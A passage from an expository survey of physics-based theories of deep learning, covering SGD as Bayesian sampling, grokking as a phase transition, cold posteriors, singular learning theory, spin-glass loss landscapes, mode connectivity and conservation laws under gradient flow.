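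Ringel's other two grounds concern the networks themselves. He sees little reason to think that deep learning is inherently out of equilibrium, as life is. He also sees no reason why overparameterized networks should behave like glasses, materials whose atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement long before they reach equilibrium. He adds that other researchers have found SGD to be roughly Bayesian.

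Since SGD generally violates detailed balance, this defense works better for a network's outputs than for its weights. The weights can circulate among different settings, or still be drifting in flat directions when training stops, without affecting a prediction about outputs, as long as the outputs stay the same. But moving the weights in a direction where the training loss is flat can still change the outputs on new inputs, so researchers have to compare the theory with trained networks.

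### The Boltzmann distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Suppose a network learns by Langevin training with weight decay of strength γ. Let the loss be a sum over the N examples instead of an average, with l_k = (f(x_k; w) − y_k)²/2. The energy is this sum plus γ|w|²/2, so the Boltzmann distribution is a product of two factors:

p(w) ∝ exp(−(l₁ + … + l_N)/T) · exp(−γ|w|²/(2T))

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data given the weights. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. The first factor above is the likelihood of the labels if each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance T. The second is a Gaussian prior under which each weight has variance T/γ. The equilibrium distribution is therefore exactly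 the Bayesian posterior under these two assumptions.

With cross-entropy, each example's loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the posterior has T = 1 when the loss is summed over examples. For the average loss used elsewhere, the same distribution has T = 1/N, or 0.00002 for 50,000 images.

Theorists can then predict the outputs by averaging over the posterior, without simulating any training. The average is easiest to calculate when the hidden layers are infinitely wide and the final layer's weights shrink as 1/√width. A network with random weights then computes a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, which statisticians call a Gaussian process. The function that the network should learn can be split into independent patterns. If random networks produce a certain pattern with variance v, Ringel's approximation for large T says that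 the trained network learns a fraction

v/(v + T/N)

of it. With v = 0.01 and T = 1, the network learns half of the pattern from 100 examples and 90% from 900. Random networks produce simple patterns with larger variance, so trained networks learn those patterns from fewer examples.

Plain SGD does not sample this posterior, because its noise is not uniform. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* shows how to choose the training settings so that SGD with a constant learning rate approximately samples it near a minimum.

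### Grokking as a first-order transition

Some networks that learn simple arithmetic do badly on new examples for a long time and then improve abruptly, which researchers call grokking. People usually describe grokking as a change over training time, but it also occurs as the amount of data increases. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) calculate how the equilibrium state changes with the amount of data, the noise or the width, rather than with training time.

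In their first model, the correct output depends on a single direction w* in a space of d dimensions. With z = w*·x, the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)

so it has a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons. For each neuron, the theory tracks one number, the overlap Φ between its incoming weights and w*. For large d, the probability of an overlap has the form exp(−d·S(Φ)), where S does not grow with d.

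This form explains why the change is abrupt. Suppose S has two valleys, one at Φ = 0 and another near Φ = 1. If d = 150 and the first valley is lower by 0.1, a neuron is about e¹⁵, or 3 million, times as likely to be in the first valley as in the second. A small change in the settings can make the second valley the lower one, and the typical overlap then jumps from 0 to nearly 1. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and boiling water is an example.

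When some neurons jump into alignment with w*, the network's remaining error shrinks, which weakens the force pulling the others toward alignment. Over a range of settings, the two valleys therefore stay equally deep, and aligned and unaligned neurons coexist. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned neurons to droplets in a compressed vapor. Each droplet that forms relieves the pressure, so the vapor does not condense all at once.

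The location of the transition depends on a single combination of settings,

u = N²a²/(T²dm)

where a² sets the typical size of the output weights. For ε = −0.3, the theory puts the transition at u ≈ 30.2. Rubin and colleagues tested this with 200 networks at N = 3,000, d = 150, m = 700 and a² = 8/700. For these numbers, u reaches 30.2 when T falls to 0.18. The networks did begin to learn the cubic part around T = 0.18, and the change became sharper as the researchers enlarged the networks and the data together.

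An infinitely wide Gaussian-process network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because its prior treats all cubic functions of the 150 inputs alike. The finite network learns the direction w* from the easy linear part and reuses it for the cubic part. Unlike the simplest infinite-width theory, equilibrium theory can therefore describe neurons that adapt to the data.

However, Rubin and colleagues trained their networks by Langevin dynamics, with low learning rates and for long enough to reach equilibrium. The agreement confirms their approximations for the equilibrium state but doesn't show whether SGD reaches that state. Their calculation also replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones. They acknowledge this and show in separate experiments that the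 neurons align in the same way when there is a gap.

The theory has no variable for training time, so it cannot predict how long a network takes to grok. A first-order transition suggests a reason for a delay, since a barrier separates the two valleys and a system can stay in the higher one for a while, as very pure water can stay liquid above its boiling point. But the length of the delay depends on the dynamics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites Rubin and colleagues as the strongest justification for treating sudden changes during training as genuine phase transitions. It also lists training time among the quantities that drive their transition, but Rubin and colleagues never varied it.

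Other theorists dispute that grokking is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites one account in which grokking is a slow relaxation, like that of a glass, with no phase transition. The paper proposes to test such claims by varying the size of the system, as physicists do with magnets. A true transition sharpens as the system grows, which distinguishes it from a smooth crossover. The order of the transition then needs a separate test, because several mechanisms are compatible with sudden improvement after a long delay.

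### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with the posterior directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones. They recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated each distinct set of labels as a different function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such functions, and the network can probably express all of them while fitting the training data perfectly.

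They ran SGD a million times from random initial weights, each time stopping after the first epoch with no training errors. They also drew a million functions from the posterior, using the infinite-width Gaussian process. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

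The runs stopped as soon as the network fit the data, so they had no time to reach equilibrium. The result is therefore good evidence for Ringel's approach, at least for this kind of prediction. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and with other training rules such as Adam. They conclude that networks generalize well mainly because random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and that SGD adds only smaller corrections.

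Part of the agreement arises because mistakes on different test images are nearly independent, as Mingard and colleagues report. The probability of a whole set of labels is then close to a product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image, so SGD and the posterior will agree on hundreds of functions if they agree on which few images are hard. The agreement still supports the theory, but less strongly than 913 independent matches would.

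The comparison also used very wide networks, for which the Gaussian process is a good approximation, so it doesn't show that SGD would match the posterior in a narrower network whose neurons adapt strongly to the data, as they do in the grokking model.

### Cold posteriors

If the posterior is a good guide to trained networks, sampling from it at T = 1 should give predictions about as good as those of SGD. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the predictions were worse. They sampled the weights of a ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the samples' predictions. These averages improved greatly once T was below 0.1, and at T = 0.0001 they were still better than the predictions of a single SGD-trained network. For a network that classified IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between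 about 0.01 and 0.2. They called the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

A temperature of 0.01 amounts to counting every training example 100 times and using a narrower prior, which Bayesian statistics does not allow. Wenzel and colleagues first checked their sampling method for errors. In small networks constructed so that T = 1 had to be best, their method agreed with a more exact one. Neither changing the batch size from 32 to 256 nor changing the variance of the prior removed the effect. They still suspected the prior, because a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes.

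In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reached a different result with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate sampler that computes exact gradients over the whole dataset and corrects for the error of its finite steps. On CIFAR-10 it needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD. At T = 1, the averaged predictions of the sampled networks were more accurate than those of a single SGD-trained network or an ensemble of 50.

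Izmailov and colleagues traced the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in the code of Wenzel and colleagues. Augmentation in effect gives the network more data than the formula for the posterior accounts for, and a lower temperature compensates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network for film reviews showed the effect without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best for that network too, but they used a prior variance of 1/40, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had used 1. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites a study in which the effect persisted even after augmentation was built into the likelihood.

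Others blame the assumptions about noise. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that the usual priors imply that many labels are wrong, although the labels in MNIST and CIFAR are very reliable. A lower temperature corrects for this. In Gaussian process regression, every positive temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior with a different prior, but this equivalence does not hold for classification. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the cold posterior effect occurs only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits the data.

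A cold posterior is still a Boltzmann distribution, so the effect is a smaller problem for equilibrium physics than for its Bayesian interpretation. A physicist can fit the temperature T, but the theory then makes one fewer prediction, because Bayesian statistics no longer fixes T in advance.

Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues also bear on Ringel's claim about glasses. In a glass, samplers that start in different places would get stuck and give different answers. Izmailov's group ran three samplers from different starting points and compared the spread between runs with the spread within each run. The two spreads agreed closely for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, although some individual weights clearly had not mixed. So the outputs can come close to equilibrium before the weights do, but only after far more computation than training normally uses.

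But the more accurate posterior did not behave like SGD on corrupted test images. When Izmailov and colleagues added corruptions such as noise, the posterior average became less accurate than an average of SGD-trained networks, and under strong corruption it was less accurate than even a single SGD-trained network. A theory that calculated the posterior perfectly would have predicted the wrong ranking. Equilibrium predictions therefore seem safer when the test data resemble the training data, as they did in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues.

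### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a Bayesian theory for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In such models the posterior need not approach a Gaussian as the data increase, so textbook statistics fails. The theory assigns each region of weight space a free energy

F ≈ N·L + λ log N

plus smaller terms, where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity. It is half the number of parameters in an ordinary model and smaller if some directions leave the function unchanged. The posterior concentrates where F is lowest. Because N grows faster than log N, it prefers simple regions when data are scarce and regions with lower loss when data are plentiful, and it can jump from one to the other at a critical N.

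These jumps occur as the dataset grows, whereas networks change suddenly during training on a fixed dataset, so the theory raises the same question as the equilibrium account of grokking. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) examines both kinds of change in a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrow tips form a regular polygon. The pentagon solution leaves out one feature and has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7, compared with 0.048 and λ = 8.5 for the hexagon.

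The theory predicts that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and sampling showed the switch between 600 and 700. Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and these plateaus corresponded to the same family of polygons. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has higher posterior probability with 1,000 examples.

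Chen and colleagues accept that there is "no *necessary* relation" between Bayesian transitions and sudden changes in training, since a high barrier may keep SGD from following the posterior. But they argue that both depend on the same geometry, because the points where the gradient of the loss is zero determine where the posterior concentrates and where SGD slows down. They propose that every sudden change in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but not the reverse. Their analysis supports this for most of the changes they saw and is inconclusive for two.

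This hypothesis would rule out some changes, mainly those that lower the loss without raising λ. Even with it, the Bayesian theory does not predict which of the allowed changes SGD will make, or when, so a theory of the dynamics is still needed.

Researchers can also use λ without assuming that SGD samples the posterior. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues took the weights at some point in training, ran 500 steps of Langevin sampling near them, and measured how much the loss rose. In their runs, the estimate usually went up each time the loss dropped. For the most degenerate solutions it came out negative, which is impossible for the true λ, though the order of the solutions was still right. Because the estimate needs so few steps, Chen and colleagues expect it to work for networks as large as language models, where a million training runs or 60 million epochs of sampling would be impractical.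 But it describes only the region around the weights that training has reached, so it can't be used to tell whether the posterior would have favored a different solution.

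## Loss landscapes as spin glasses

The valleys and barriers in a network's loss landscape affect whether the network can reach the weights that equilibrium theory favors. The best-known proposal about this landscape compares it to the energy landscape of a spin glass, a kind of disordered magnet that physicists already knew how to analyze. Researchers have since tested the comparison's assumptions and predictions.

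### Magnets with conflicting couplings

A typical spin glass is copper in which about 1% of the atoms are manganese. The manganese atoms act as spins and sit at random places. As Urbani explains, their random positions mean that some pairs tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. In the simplest models the energy is

E = −(the sum of J_ij s_i s_j over pairs of spins)

where each spin s_i is +1 or −1. The couplings J_ij are random numbers that stay fixed while the spins move. Hopfield's network has an energy of the same form, but he chose its couplings to store patterns.

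Random couplings conflict with each other. Suppose three spins have J₁₂ = J₂₃ = 1 and J₁₃ = −1. If spin 2 aligns with both of its partners, spins 1 and 3 also align, which violates the third coupling. No arrangement satisfies all three couplings, a conflict physicists call frustration, and six of the eight arrangements share the lowest energy. In a large spin glass, frustration creates a huge number of energy valleys with nearly the same depth.

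A cold spin glass does not reach equilibrium. In *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, Mézard (2023) gives the example of a sample that responds more strongly to a magnetic field applied before cooling than to the same field applied afterward, even though the final temperature is the same. Spin glasses also age, changing more slowly the longer they have been cold. Physicists can still predict some properties, such as the energy per spin, because these are nearly identical in almost all large samples. They calculate these properties by averaging over the couplings between spins, so they need to know the couplings' statistics.

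### From a network to a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, started from a network whose neurons output max(0, z), where z is the neuron's total input. Each neuron either passes z on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network's output is, up to a constant factor, a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

f = the sum over paths of X · A · w⁽¹⁾w⁽²⁾…w⁽ᴷ⁾

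Here X is the input value at the start of the path, K is the number of layers of weights, and A is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2,500 paths.

Under several assumptions, the loss then takes the following form, apart from constants:

L = Λ^(−(K−1)/2) · (the sum of X_{i₁…i_K} w_{i₁}…w_{i_K} over all i₁, …, i_K from 1 to Λ)

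The number of weights, Λ, is the K-th root of the number of paths, so Λ is 50 in the example. The squares of the weights must add up to Λ, so the weights lie on a sphere. The loss is then the energy of a spherical spin glass, in which spins can take any real value and interact in groups of K. The weights correspond to the spins, and the input values correspond to the random couplings.

Mathematicians had already counted this model's critical points, where the gradient is zero. Some are minima, and others are saddles, from which at least one direction leads downhill. At a critical point with energy uΛ, the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix H form a semicircular distribution with center −Ku and half-width 2√(K(K−1)). Going to lower energies moves the whole semicircle upward. It lies entirely above zero only if u is below −E∞, where

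E∞ = 2√((K−1)/K)

Above u = −E∞, a fixed share of directions leads downhill, so almost every critical point is a saddle. Between −E∞ and the global minimum at u = −E₀, most critical points are minima. For K = 3, E∞ is 1.633 and E₀ is 1.657, so the minima lie in a band whose width is only about 1.5% of E₀. With Λ = 1,000, the formulas give roughly e¹³ critical points in this band and e³⁴⁷ altogether.

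Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD gets past the saddles and stops in the band. In their model, reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long. They considered this unimportant in practice because the global minimum often overfits the training data.

"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" tested the theory by training 1,000 networks of each of five sizes, with 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. After rescaling, test losses varied less among larger networks, and simulated spin glasses showed the same trend. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 in the smallest networks to 0.41 in the largest, so finding a minimum with slightly lower training loss mattered less for test loss in large networks.

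These results are weak evidence for the mapping. A network with one hidden layer has K = 2, which makes the spin-glass energy quadratic. On a sphere, such an energy has only two equally deep minima, so the mapping predicts no band of minima at different depths for the networks in the experiment. The losses would also become more alike if large networks had no bad minima.

### What the mapping assumes

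The table compares the main assumptions with real networks.

| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Each path has its own input value, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution | All paths that start at the same pixel share its value |
| Every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input | The inputs and weights determine which neurons are active |
| Redundancy: a small set of distinct weights could replace all the weights with little loss of accuracy | Large networks often have this property |
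| Uniformity: every product of K distinct weights appears about equally often | A path takes one weight from each layer, so many products never appear |
| The squared weights add up to a fixed number | The length of the weight vector usually changes during training |

The evidence for redundancy is fairly good. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's weights were redundant, and in their own test, limiting each weight to three possible values lowered accuracy by less than 2.5%. Independence is much harder to defend. The example network needs 2,500 independent input values, but a 10 × 10 pixel image has only 100.

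Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged from the start that some assumptions might be unrealistic. A follow-up note, *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015), asked other researchers whether some of them could be dropped. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) argues that two of the seven assumptions are unrealistic: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the data. It also points out that the correct answers drop out of the final formula, so the landscape would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn.

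Kawaguchi proved a stronger result with fewer assumptions. For networks without nonlinear functions, trained with squared-error loss, every local minimum is a global minimum under mild conditions on the data. He extended this to networks with max(0, z) neurons, but only by still assuming that activity is random and independent of the data. Averaging over this random activity makes the network linear. Training can be difficult even without bad minima, because networks with more than one hidden layer can have saddles with no downward curvature.

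Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the mapping to other activation functions, which removed one restriction but not the main problem. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that more recent work no longer tries to derive explicit links to spin glasses and instead uses similar random functions as test cases for gradient descent. Huang and Deng still describe the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical networks. The mapping cannot be derived for a real network's loss because nobody knows how to obtain the spin-glass energy when paths share inputs and labels matter.

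### Training compared with a cooling glass

A network might still behave like a glass even if the derivation fails. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for such behavior during training. Starting SGD from random weights resembles a quench, in which physicists suddenly cool a hot material. They recorded the loss over time and how far the weights moved after a waiting time t_w:

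Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = the average over all weights of [w_i(t_w + t) − w_i(t_w)]²

In equilibrium, Δ depends only on the elapsed time t. In an aging system it also depends on t_w, because an older system takes longer to move the same distance.

For comparison, they calculated the same quantities for the spherical spin glass with K = 3, quenched to a temperature of 0.5, below the 0.61 at which it becomes glassy. They trained four overparameterized networks, from one with a single hidden layer to a ResNet-18. They also reduced the one-hidden-layer network from 10,000 hidden neurons to 10, too few to fit its training images.

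| | Spin glass | Overparameterized networks | Network with 10 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy or loss | Levels off above the global minimum | Approaches zero | Levels off above zero |
| Δ at short times | Same curve for every t_w, up to a plateau | No common curve or plateau | Same curve for different t_w |
| Aging | Continues | Stops once the loss is near zero | Continues |

The common curve and plateau indicate that a system is moving within a valley it cannot easily leave. The overparameterized networks showed no sign of this. Once the loss was near zero, their weights diffused along the bottom of the landscape, and dividing the curves for different waiting times by the strength of the gradient noise made them roughly coincide. The ResNet-18 run was too short to show this stage clearly.

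Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that these networks slowed down before they reached the bottom because more and more directions become nearly flat as the loss falls, so the gradient gives less and less information about where to go. They argue that barriers were not the cause. Crossing large barriers with this many weights would take exponentially long, yet the loss reached zero. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons also aged, although earlier theory suggests that such wide networks have no barriers. Nearly flat directions also cause the spin glass to age initially, but it remains in high, wide minima.

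This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the flat directions from how the weights moved and from curvature measurements in earlier papers. They suggest that a phase transition separates an easy, overparameterized regime from a hard, glassy one. Comparing 10 neurons with 10,000 shows that the two regimes differ, but not whether the change between them is sharp.

Aging therefore doesn't prove that a landscape is rugged. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports glass-like behavior during grokking, based on copies of a network that branch off at different times and then train separately. Copies that branched at the start lost their similarity in two stages with a plateau between them, while copies that branched after 100 or 1,000 steps stayed almost identical for a long time. The plateau is better evidence of trapping than the aging is, but the trapping eventually ends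 and the network resumes exploring.

### Paths between solutions

If the spin-glass picture were right, high barriers would separate the minima that different training runs find. In the model of Choromanska and colleagues, the barrier between a typical minimum and the global one grows in proportion to Λ. In 2018, groups led by Garipov and Draxler independently found low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a set of weights with low loss. According to *Model Merging* (2026), Draxler's group found paths that were essentially flat in both training and test loss.

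The path usually has to bend. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that joins solutions w₁ and w₂ by a curve with one adjustable point v:

w(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)v + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1

The researchers then train v to lower the average loss along the curve. For example, the loss (|w|² − 1)² for two weights is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. A straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) meets a barrier at the center, where the loss is 1. The curve with v = (0, 2) avoids this barrier by staying close to the circle, and its loss never exceeds 0.0625.

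Paths can also join solutions found with different training settings. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) joined a solution from standard training to others found with larger batches, with Adam, with poorly chosen initial weights or without data augmentation. The paths can still be hard to find. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that one earlier method had worked only for solutions close together in weight space and that another was unreliable for independently trained networks. It introduces a more reproducible layer-by-layer method. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence from generative models, which produce data such as images, and contrastive models, which learn to tell related inputs from unrelated ones.

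Theory supports these findings for sufficiently wide networks. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) dropped the spin-glass simplifications and studied conditions that prevent bad local minima. They showed that in networks with one hidden layer, the set of parameters with loss below any given value becomes connected as the layer widens. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that this set is connected in deep networks with enough parameters and piecewise-linear activation functions such as max(0, z).

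However, experiments on mode connectivity examine only the solutions that training finds, so they cannot rule out isolated minima elsewhere. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, emphasize rare regions of high local entropy, where solutions are unusually dense. If training tends to find these regions, its solutions could be connected even though most of the landscape is rugged. SGD also would not necessarily follow a low-loss path between solutions, so mode connectivity is not evidence that a network reaches equilibrium.

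### Counting critical points with structured data

The method that mathematicians used to count critical points does not itself require independent couplings. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of critical points of a random loss:

∫ E[ |det H(w)| given ∇L(w) = 0 ] · p_w(0) dw

Here p_w(0) is the probability density of a zero gradient at w, and the determinant accounts for how quickly the gradient changes near w. To use the formula, theorists need the joint statistics of the gradient and H, which they can calculate for some models with more realistic data. The counting method can therefore be adapted to these models, even though the mapping to a spin glass fails.

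Tsironis and Moustakas (2025), in *Landscape Complexity for the Empirical Risk of Generalized Linear Models*, applied the formula to data with correlated components, such as the brightnesses of neighboring pixels. They analyzed perceptrons, which are networks with a single layer of weights, including one that has to separate two datasets with different correlations. Under a technical hypothesis, their results are exact in the limit of large dimension. But they calculate the logarithm of the average number of critical points, and a few unusual datasets can dominate that average. If one dataset in a million has 10¹² critical points and the others have one each, the average is about a million.

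*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) instead calculates the average of the logarithm, which describes typical datasets better. Its main example is phase retrieval, in which a model must recover a hidden signal from measurements whose signs are missing. The paper calculates how many examples per dimension are enough to eliminate all bad local minima. It also determines when one eigenvalue of H separates from the rest, with an eigenvector related to the signal. Unlike in the spin-glass mapping, the landscape here depends on what the model has to learn.

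Random matrices also describe some features of H in deep networks. Huang and Deng report that trained networks have a large group of eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones, and that SGD moves mainly along the eigenvectors of the larger ones. At high loss, many eigenvalues are negative, as in the spin glass. Theorists often compare the group near zero with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from independent random data. But large eigenvalues are more common in real networks than this law predicts, so it is only a rough guide to the eigenvalues of H.

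The new landscape calculations are still far from deep networks, because they treat models with one layer of trained weights. Mézard argues that understanding deep networks requires a new chapter of spin-glass theory, one for structured data. Besides correlations, he includes in that structure the low effective dimension of real data (natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values) and the way small parts combine into larger ones at several levels.

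## Conservation laws, and what finite training steps do to them

Many of the flat directions in a loss landscape come from parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's outputs the same. For example, doubling all the incoming weights of a max(0, z) neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, as does using any other positive factor. Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys of low loss to such rescalings and to swaps of whole neurons. In physics, continuous symmetries imply conservation laws. Gradient flow similarly keeps certain combinations of weights constant, even though the loss keeps falling. Real training, which takes finite steps, changes these combinations, and theorists can often calculate how fast.

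### Noether's theorem and gradient flow

In 1918 Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of a physical system gives a conserved quantity, provided the system's motion follows from a Lagrangian. The Lagrangian is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For example, a marble that slides without friction in a round bowl keeps its angular momentum about the bowl's vertical axis, because turning the bowl around that axis changes nothing.

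Gradient flow falls outside this class because the slope of the loss sets the velocity of the weights, whereas in Newton's mechanics the slope of the energy sets the acceleration. The marble keeps its total energy because the laws of motion don't change over time. The rule for gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L, doesn't change over time either, but the loss falls with no kinetic energy to offset it. In the round bowl, gradient flow would carry the marble straight toward the center. Its angular momentum would be zero, and the constant quantity would be its direction from the center.

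A different argument connects symmetry to conservation here. Suppose that small moves in the direction v(w) leave the loss unchanged. Then v is perpendicular to the gradient, and since the weights move only along the gradient, they never move along v. If v is itself the gradient of some function Q(w), then

dQ/dt = v · dw/dt = −v · ∇L = 0

and Q stays constant. Unlike angular momentum, Q depends only on where the weights are and not on their velocity.

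Some symmetries fail the condition that v must be a gradient. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the example of a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Of its four independent continuous symmetries, three stretch the hidden layer along some axis and give three conservation laws. The fourth rotates the hidden layer and adds none. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that independent conservation laws always come with independent symmetries of the loss, but the converse is false.

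Momentum gives the weights inertia, which brings training closer to Newtonian mechanics. For the same network, a formula in *Keep the Momentum* (2024) gives one conserved quantity, which comes from the rotation. It resembles angular momentum multiplied by a factor that grows with time to offset friction. The stretches no longer give conservation laws, because stretching the weights also changes their kinetic energy.

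### Two weights and their product

The smallest network with a conservation law multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so its loss depends only on the product p = w₁w₂. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to p. Under gradient flow,

dw₁/dt = −g·w₂ and dw₂/dt = −g·w₁

The squares w₁² and w₂² therefore change at the same rate, −2g·w₁w₂, so their difference Q = w₁² − w₂² stays constant and the weights move along a hyperbola.

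This law determines which solution training finds. If the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, every pair of weights with product 1 is a solution. Gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5), where Q = 0, ends at (1, 1). From (2, 0), where Q = 4, it ends near (2.06, 0.49). The two networks give the same outputs, but the largest curvature at a solution is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first network and 4.47 for the second. Huang and Deng point out that rescaling can change the curvature arbitrarily in this way, so a flat minimum alone does not indicate a better function.

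A finite step of size η replaces w₁ by w₁ − ηg·w₂ and w₂ by w₂ − ηg·w₁. When one squares both and subtracts, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

Q(next) = (1 − η²g²) · Q

With η = 0.1 and g = 1, each step removes 1% of the conserved quantity. The losses become smaller as training proceeds, because g approaches zero. Near a solution of curvature h, each full-data step multiplies g by 1 − ηh, and adding up all the remaining steps gives a total fractional loss of about

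ηg²/[h(2 − ηh)]

For η = 0.1, h = 2 and g = 0.5, the total is 0.7%. The conservation law is therefore a good approximation in this network when the steps are small.

### How many laws a network has

A large network has many such quantities, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) gives a way to count those that are conserved for every dataset. At a given point in weight space, different datasets produce gradients in different directions. A quantity conserved for every dataset cannot change along any of these directions, or along any others that the weights can reach by combining moves. Similarly, a driver can't slide a car sideways but can get it into a parking space by steering back and forth. Under a mild regularity condition, the number of independent conservation laws near that point is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions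 in which the weights can move, either directly or by combining moves.

A network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons, one output and no biases has 2,525 weights. If the hidden neurons output max(0, z), Marcotte and colleagues' result gives exactly 25 laws, one for each hidden neuron. Under each law, the sum of the neuron's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights stays constant. If the hidden neurons are linear, there are 325 laws, because the network has many more symmetries. The 25 laws leave the weights free to move in 2,500 dimensions, so they restrict training but are far from determining its course.

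In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extended the count of conservation laws to parts of modern networks. In a transformer's attention layer, the query and key weight matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others. They affect the layer's output only through their product, much like w₁ and w₂. Marcotte and colleagues found all the laws of a single attention layer and showed that a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, leaves the block's laws unchanged. Nguyen and Montúfar have since completed the list for attention layers with several heads.

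These laws depend on the training rule as well as the architecture. Marcotte and colleagues also examined a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conservation laws except in the two-weight network, where |w₁| − |w₂| stays constant. Engineers usually train transformers with Adam or similar rules, so the laws for attention rarely apply in practice.

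### Weight decay and the modified loss

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, calculated how ordinary training breaks three kinds of conservation laws.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the outputs the same | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Add the same number to all the weights from one neuron to the scores | The sum of those weights |
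| Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input by its mean and spread over the minibatch | Multiply the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number | The squared length of those weights |
| A max(0, z) neuron | Multiply the incoming weights by a positive number and divide the outgoing ones by it | The difference between their squared lengths |

Weight decay of strength λ makes the sum in the first row shrink as exp(−λt) and the squared quantities as exp(−2λt). Multiplying each quantity by the inverse factor corrects for this. For the two-weight network, exp(2λt) · (w₁² − w₂²) stays constant. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that a correction of this kind works in general, and *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) relies on that result to leave weight decay out of its analysis.

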